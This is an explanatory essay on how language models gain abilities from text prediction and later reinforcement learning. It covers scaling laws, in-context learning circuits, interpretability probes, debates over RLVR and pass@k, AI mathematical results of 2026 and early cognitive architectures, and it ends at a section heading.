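| What the network has learned | Loss in bits per character, roughly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Which letters are common and how often spaces occur | 5 |
| Which words exist, and some punctuation | 3 to 4 |
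| Which words tend to occur together | under 3 |
| Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense | 2 |
| Pronouns, genres and a few human-sounding sentences in a row | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | 0.7 |

A network learns its early lessons quickly because almost every character gives evidence about them. Later lessons apply rarely and reduce the average loss very little. A network that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" for "Janelle" would lower its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guessed. The remaining errors include ice cream that melts in a freezer, or a character who dies and is alive again ten sentences later. Each adds a tiny amount to the average loss, but a network can only eliminate them by learning something about freezers and death.

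This argument shows what a network would have to learn to reach a very low loss, but not that training would ever get it there. Gwern did not find the argument convincing before GPT-3. Training might have needed more text than exists, or networks might have kept storing facts without ever learning to reason.

### A written multiplication

Take the example that Marks and colleagues use, 347 × 28, and suppose the answer, 9,716, comes straight after the equals sign. How large a penalty the model gets depends on how much arithmetic it has learned:

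| What the model knows | Answers still possible | Penalty if it treats them as equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| A four-digit number comes next | 9,000 | 13.1 bits |
| The answer is between 9,000 and 9,999 | 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| It also ends in 6, because 7 × 8 = 56 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| How to multiply | 1 | 0 bits |

Partial knowledge of multiplication already improves a model's predictions, so training can build the skill in pieces. Prediction is easier still when the text shows the working for 347 × 28: 347 × 8 = 2,776, then 347 × 20 = 6,940, then 2,776 + 6,940 = 9,716. After "97", the next digit comes from the tens column, where 7 + 4 = 11 and nothing carries over from the units, so the model only has to write a 1. Each token needs only a small calculation because the earlier results are already in the text.

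A model could memorise the answers to arithmetic problems instead of learning a general method. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method for addition would take up, so memorising works well at first. There are only 81,000 ways to multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one, but 8.1 billion ways to multiply two five-digit numbers. With enough varied examples, the general method takes up less space than the memorised answers would.

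Language models learn arithmetic unevenly. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) tested two of Meta's Llama 2 models on problems such as 592 × 392, which equals 232,064. Without writing out any steps, both models confidently and correctly gave 2 as the first digit, which depends on the whole calculation. But they often got the last digit of such products wrong, even though finding it requires only multiplying the last digits of the two numbers, here 2 × 2.

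### GPT-2 and tasks outside its training

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of whether a model can learn tasks from ordinary text. They had noticed that web pages often demonstrate tasks by accident. On one page in their collection, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and that it's "somewhat better in French: 'parfum'", so a model that predicts the last word has translated "perfume" into French.

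The team collected 8 million pages to which users of the website Reddit had linked with some approval from other users. It trained four transformers on them, the largest of which, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights. It then tried them on standard tests without any further training, by writing each prompt so that a correct answer would be a natural continuation:

| Task | End of the prompt | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
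|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | "A:" | 55 | People: 89 |
| French to English | A French sentence and "=" | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations: 33.5 |
| Summarising news | "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 |
| Factual questions | A question, after some sample answers | 4.1% | Systems that search documents: 30–50% |

Most of these scores are poor, and GPT-2 barely beat chance at summarising. But on the first task it matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 example questions. Leaving out "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary, lowered the summary score by 6.4 points, so the model had linked the phrase to the task. The translation score surprised the researchers because they had filtered out pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes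 of text.

GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many factual questions as the smallest of the four models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) therefore predicted that more computing power and data would bring further gains. The same announcement reported that GPT-2 sometimes made errors such as writing about fires burning under water.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI tested that prediction with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) focuses mainly on what it calls in-context learning. Someone puts a few examples of a task in the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. Its weights do not change, so whatever it picks up from the examples is gone when the next prompt begins.

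For arithmetic, they wrote 2,000 random problems of each kind and accepted only exact answers. These are the percentages GPT-3 got right, with the scores for prompts without examples as *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists them:

| Problem | No examples in the prompt | Several examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
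| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |

The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and everything else less than 10 per cent of the time.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating. But it did better on numbers that are common in text, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), so memory still played some part. Much smaller models have since become reliable at simple sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a Llama 3 base model with 8 billion weights got every addition and subtraction right.

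Another test used a puzzle that GPT-3 is unlikely to have seen often. Brown's team inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8 per cent of these puzzles without examples, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with many. It almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly, however many examples it had.

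Brown's team left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it learned in training. Later experiments found evidence of both. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random answers, such as a positive film review labelled "negative", and the models did nearly as well as with correct ones, so they must have used the examples mostly to recognise the kind of task. In 2023 a team at Google reversed all the labels in the examples. The largest models followed the reversed rule and small ones did not, so large models, at least, can learn from the prompt a rule that contradicts their training.

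### Circuits for in-context learning

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, led by Catherine Olsson, proposed that pairs of these heads account for much of in-context learning. Suppose a story has mentioned "Dursley", which the model reads as "Durs" and "ley", and the text has just reached "Durs" again:

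1. A head in an early layer has attached to every token a record of the token before it, so the earlier "ley" carries the record "Durs".
2. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, searches for a token whose record matches the current one, and finds "ley".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, including ones that never occurred together in training. Olsson's team also found heads that match similar tokens instead of identical ones, and these could continue a list of translations. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when models also suddenly got better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models took away most of this ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

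In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues found other heads that produce a compact summary of the task in a prompt, such as "give the opposite". Adding this summary to a model's activity on an unrelated prompt could make the model perform the task. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models. Removing the task-summary heads impaired learning from examples more than removing the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of the task-summary heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training, so copying patterns may be a step towards a more abstract mechanism.

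### A board the network had never seen

A predictor could in principle do well by learning which tokens tend to follow which, without representing anything the tokens refer to. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They gave it neither the rules nor any sign that there was a board.

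The network learned to name legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible first moves and trained a new network on the rest. The new network's error rate on games with the missing opening was only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read from the first network's activity whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong for 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when it read from an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to change the colour of a disc. The network's predictions then closely matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position,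 compared with 2.7 without the alteration. This worked even for positions that cannot occur in a real game.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, showed in 2023 that an even simpler probe could read the board if it looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In 2024, Adam Karvonen found a similar board in a network trained on written chess games. These results bear on Yudkowsky's old worry about words with no connection to the world. The names of the squares were arbitrary to the network, but it could learn how the squares were related from the order in which the names appeared in the games.

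A model can predict well without representing its subject accurately, though. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys. The models gave legal turns nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers included impossible streets, and closing 1 per cent of the real streets lowered one model's accuracy to 67 per cent. Ordinary text is less regular than Othello games, so a language model may represent some subjects accurately and others as inconsistently as these models represented Manhattan.

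### Tracing computations in current models

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a method for following individual computations through a full-sized language model. They trained a more readable component to imitate parts of the model. The component splits the model's activity into "features" that respond to recognisable things. They then drew a graph of which features influence which others, and tested the graph by changing features in the model itself.

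Their colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "The opposite of small is", the graph leads from features for "small" and "antonym" to one that makes the model say "large". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that when the researchers replaced the "antonym" activity with activity for "synonym", the answer became "little". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary, explains that the model rhymes by choosing the last word of a line first and then writing a line that leads to it. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the second line ended in "habit" instead. So a model that outputs one token at a time can still plan several words ahead. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2025) highlights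 another result, that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits.

The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately.

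Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, which could have produced some of these circuits. But Marks and colleagues report that features usually represent similar concepts before and after post-training, and *Modular Arithmetic* found comparable structure in base models. Those models handled the units, tens and hundreds of a sum along separate paths, even the ones that read "147" as a single token. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could read the first digit of an answer from a model's activity before the model wrote it.

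A model sometimes learns several methods for a task instead of one general procedure. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, changed its method of addition with the number of digits. Researchers may also have missed much of what models learn, since Anthropic's team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

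### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a model's loss depends on its size and training. They trained transformers with as few as 768 weights and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When there was plenty of text, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights. Doubling N therefore cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, and increasing N tenfold cuts it by about 16 per cent. Reducing the loss depended much more on scale than on insight into how to organise a mind, because the design of the network made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2, which had 48 narrower layers.

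Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for long and short runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Their formula for the loss is:

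**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

- **E** is the loss of a perfect predictor.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss from having only N weights.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

The team at DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla with about as much computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants fitted the data badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which give:

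| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

These losses use natural logarithms, so 1.97 is about 2.8 bits per token. The two models' predicted losses differ by less than 2 per cent, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

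For years these laws had no explanation. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the first theory that predicts the exponent for the amount of text. It uses two measurements of the language: how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates from small models to large ones.

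### Were the new abilities sudden?

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of apparent cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In one of Wei's later examples, three OpenAI models of increasing size were prompted to translate "I like to play soccer and tennis" into Spanish. The two smaller models repeated the English sentence, and the largest translated it correctly.

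Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has five tokens, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Steady progress in getting each token right looks like a sudden jump when an answer counts only if every token is right. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, and most of the jump disappeared. It also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

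This is good evidence that nothing sudden has to happen inside the model. It helps much less with forecasting, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and people usually care about the whole answer. Wei's team had itself reported that models could assign steadily more probability to the right answers while their test scores stayed flat. To predict when a score will rise, forecasters need to know which smoother measure to watch and how it relates to the task, and they can't learn either from the overall loss. A 2024 study led by Zhengxiao Du also found tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring.

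Gwern asked in 2020 what abilities models would gain if their loss fell further, and answered "I don't know". The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* rejected the argument that falling loss would lead to AGI. It predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it", which turned out to be badly wrong. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well models would do on a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best models then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50.3 per cent.

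OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 in 2023 were somewhat better. The company used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss and its success rate on a set of programming problems. But on a test of judging whether a bet was sensible, regardless of whether it paid off, earlier models had got worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly every question right.

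## How much of today's ability comes from text prediction, and how much from later training?

GPT-3 learned everything it could do from predicting text. The systems of 2025 and 2026 start the same way, but then practise on many problems whose answers a program can check. Saying that their general ability "came from imitating text" therefore leaves out a phase of training. It isn't clear how much of their ability comes from this practice, because it might teach a model something new or only make it better at using what it already had.

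### Practice with checkable answers

Developers call this phase reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics problems with a definite answer and programming problems with tests that the code must pass. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a mathematics problem, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at the problem, which differ because it picks tokens at random.
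2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each reward and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every attempt a score.
4. Training changes the weights slightly, so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become more likely and those in attempts with negative scores become less likely.

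The scores depend on how many attempts succeed (leaving out a second reward that DeepSeek gave for correct formatting):

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A successful attempt changes the model most when few of the other attempts succeed. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so this method only works on a model that already succeeds sometimes. The checker also checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

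### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, and the model made about 5.3 million attempts in total. Over the course of training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

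The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, as the model went back over its work more often. Nobody had told it to do this. Longer, more careful attempts were presumably right more often, so training made them more common.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement. R1-Zero scored 88.1 per cent on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad held after DeepSeek had finished collecting the base model's training text.

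R1-Zero was much weaker at other tasks. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it scored only 46.6 per cent on a test of following instructions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, using worked examples, further reinforcement learning and ratings of helpfulness. R1 scored 83.3 per cent on the instructions test, but its score of 79.8 per cent on AIME was hardly better than R1-Zero's.

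DeepSeek argued that a model which only copies human reasoning can do no better than its examples, and that reinforcement learning removes this limit. But it also credited the base model, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. That training let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

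### Giving the base model more chances

A score of 15.6 per cent means the base model already solved about one AIME problem in six. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked how many problems base models could solve given many attempts at each. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. It can be much higher than the ordinary score. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994).

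One of their experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it had not practised:

| Training steps | Average success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Later training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt, but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

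A model given hundreds of attempts might reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable but had not taught them new ways to reason. Training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

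Later results mostly agree on the general pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers models gave without reshaping how they internally represented errors in arithmetic.

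### Can practice teach something new?

The fall in the table may partly reflect how pass@k works. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, consider a problem that a model has solved once in eight attempts. If the model's true chance of success is 1 in 8, it will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. But the practice still makes the model favour one kind of solution, which can make it fail other problems that need a different kind. Most practice is on problems like this one, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

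Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained. They then trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. Their method gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so a model that fails every attempt can still learn by making those answers less likely. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

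The length of training may matter too. The runs in the table stopped at 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps and reported that it could do some tasks that its base model could not, however many attempts the base model had. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both results could be right because training first strengthens solutions that the model already finds often. Rare, better solutions start to become more common only once the frequent ones have little left to gain.

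*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a similar middle position. Reinforcement learning mostly helps the model select correct answers to problems the base model can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of the base model's ability.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "new" ability. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so in a trivial sense the base model can already produce every proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution. In practice, it matters whether a solution turns up once in a hundred attempts or once in a trillion. If training makes a one-in-a-trillion solution common, it has in practice given the model a new ability. Yue and colleagues showed that much of the gain in their models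 came from solutions the base model could already find in something like a hundred attempts, but the same can't be assumed of the much longer training that leading companies now do.

### How developers divide their computing power

The share of computing power used in each phase is a rough measure of how much developers rely on it. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts pretraining at 90 to 99 per cent of training computation when European officials were drafting the EU AI Act. DeepSeek-R1 was still within that range. DeepSeek had reported roughly 2.66 million hours of processor time for pretraining, and R1's later training took another 147,000 hours, about 5 per cent of the total.

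Later training's share of computing has since grown. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports a complete training programme in which reinforcement learning alone used 17 per cent of the computing, not counting what went into generating data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that, for very small models, the most efficient share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million weights to 28 per cent at 680 million. Leading models are thousands of times larger, so extending that trend to them would be risky.

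At least one developer seems to have spent more on reinforcement learning than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor said this of its coding model Composer 1.5, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing company Digital Applied. The largest companies rarely publish how much each phase used. Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, but it isn't broken down by phase.

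### What later training added

A small share of the computing can still produce a large share of the improvement. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point about the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. His figures for OpenAI's models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, show how much this leaves out:

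| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general index of capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, and SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built all three, and the GPT-5 series, on one base model. If so, later training accounts for nearly all of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but not the same emphasis on reasoning, gained 10 points over GPT-4o. Both kinds of training helped, but later training helped more over this period.

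Overall AI capability has followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links the speedup to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, though the timing fits only loosely, since OpenAI did not release its reasoning model o1 until September 2024.

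Some of these gains come from letting a model write more before it answers. Ord argues in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that this accounts for most of the recent improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that extra computing at answer time is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they could not have done with any amount of extra writing. The effects of longer answers and reinforcement learning are hard to separate in R1-Zero, because it learned to use long answers well through reinforcement learning.

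Dividing the credit into percentages would be misleading. DeepSeek's base model solved about a sixth of the AIME math problems before reinforcement learning. Without pretraining, it would have solved none, so reinforcement learning would have had no successes to strengthen.

### Does imitation stop at the human level?

In a 2023 post called "GPTs are predictors, not imitators", Yudkowsky argued that the task of predicting what people write does not limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can demand much more than writing it did. For example, a scientist who writes up an experiment only has to record the result, but a model has to predict it from the description of the method. A person may also take hours to write a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time.

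His most extreme example uses a hash function, which turns a text into a scrambled code. Computing the code is easy, but recovering the text from the code is practically impossible. If a web page lists the code before the text, a perfect predictor would have to recover the text from the code, although the page's author only had to compute the code from the text.

Yudkowsky is right that the training task has no ceiling at the human level, but a model won't necessarily learn to do everything the task demands. No language model has learned to reverse a good hash function from reading such pages, for example. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that people are in a similar position. On one common theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input, and doing that perfectly would also take far more intelligence than anyone has.

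Language models already predict text better than people do. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token of ordinary web text, and even quite small language models did better. Those models were far worse than people at nearly everything else, so a model can be better than people at predicting text without being better at physics.

A model trained by imitation can also outperform the people it imitates, because their mistakes can cancel out. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000. When they had it choose its most probable moves, it played at about 1,500. Different beginners make different blunders, so the move most of them would choose is often better than any one player's move. The method didn't work for a model trained on players rated up to 1,500, and it can't produce a good move that hardly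 anyone in the data would play.

A good predictor of human text has to reproduce human errors. To predict the record of a chess game between beginners, for example, it has to predict their bad moves. Reinforcement learning changes this by rewarding the right answer, even if few people would have written it. The argument that learning from human text limits a model to human ability is therefore much better applied to what a base model will show than to what a finished system can do.

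### The mathematical results of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for decades:

- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released a refutation in October, found by its AI. Anthropic published its own, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.
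- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November that he had found with Claude. He published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and after several independent checks the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the work, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".
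- **The exponent of matrix multiplication.** OpenAI's AI proved in November that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. According to Andreas Maier, an AI researcher, many experts had expected the exponent to be 2.

These results show that finished systems are not strictly limited to human ability. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an especially clear case, because much published work had assumed it was true, and a system that could only repeat claims from its sources would have kept assuming it.

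A sceptic could answer that the systems combined known methods. The ideas were not beyond human understanding, since researchers posted simpler refutations of the hypothesis within days. But people had had the same methods for years without finding the combination, and human mathematicians also mostly build on known techniques.

We can learn much less from the results about text prediction by itself. The companies published the proofs, some of which had versions in Lean, but have said little about how they trained the internal models. Kaplan confirms that reinforcement learning is part of Anthropic's usual training. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics practice in 2025 because they were hard to check automatically. Lean can check formal proofs automatically, so practice on them would be an obvious next step, but the published accounts don't show how much such practice contributed.

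Automatic checking also helps while a system is working on a problem. A system that produces 256 different answers, only one of them right, has not solved the problem unless it can identify that one. A proof checker lets it discard the 255 wrong answers, which makes the breadth that Yue and colleagues measured in base models directly useful. For instance, the startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system built on an Anthropic model for three days before it found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an old problem about quantum computers.

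### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think human data will matter less and less. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that companies have nearly used up the best human text, and that this text doesn't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of the answer.

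Silver and Sutton also worry that machines may inherit human mistakes. A machine that had learned to reason from the writing of 300 years ago might have explained the world with Newton's mechanics. To get further, it would have had to make predictions, test them and revise its explanations when they failed, because more text from the same period would not have helped much.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more through practice, a thousand times as many.

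The usual reply is that such practice works because of the pretraining that comes before it. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has far more choices than a Go program. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers, and nearly all are nonsense. A model starting from random weights would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining confines the search to answers that a person might plausibly write, which makes success common enough to learn from. Yue and colleagues add that pretraining may also keep a model from finding good answers that no person would write.

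In September 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put a similar argument to Sutton, who was not persuaded. He answered that language models learn what a person would say but get no feedback on what happens as a result. That fairly describes pretraining, but a model trained with a checker does get feedback on whether its answer was right.

Go programs at first relied on human examples but later did better without them. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from human games before it practised against itself. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games and became stronger. Language models are still trained like the first AlphaGo, starting with human examples in the form of text, and no leading developer has yet managed without them.

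## What did researchers of cognitive architectures expect, and how have their systems fared?

Every broadly capable AI built by a leading developer has started from human text, but the researchers who worked most openly towards AGI before 2015 hardly considered this approach. Most of them designed cognitive architectures, sets of modules such as memory, reasoning and goals that would work together as a mind. Unlike most authors of early scenarios, they had working programs, and some of them dated their predictions.

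### From production rules to the AGI conferences

Research on cognitive architectures grew out of psychology. Allen Newell wanted a precise way to describe how people solve problems, and he chose production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) repeats an example from a 1972 book by Newell and Herbert Simon, a thermostat with a rule that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. An architecture adds memory, senses and a procedure for choosing between rules. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar, one of the best-known architectures, in 1982. In *Soar* (1986), Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom wrote that the ultimate goal of such work was to provide the foundation for a system capable of "general intelligent behavior".

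A second community formed in the 2000s among people who thought mainstream AI had given up on that goal. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, they held conferences from 2008 and started a journal in 2009. Ben Goertzel, one of the leading figures, had co-edited a book titled "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), he recalls discussing the title with several contributors, including Pei Wang and Shane Legg. They learned later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997.

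Goertzel also named an assumption that most of this community shared, the "core AGI hypothesis". It holds that building a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is qualitatively different from building a narrow one. If so, nobody would reach AGI by improving speech recognition or translation, which were the main uses of language models at the time. The hypothesis gave the community a reason to work on general systems when few others did, but also to ignore language models, which were still narrow tools and only later became general.

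### How Soar solves a problem

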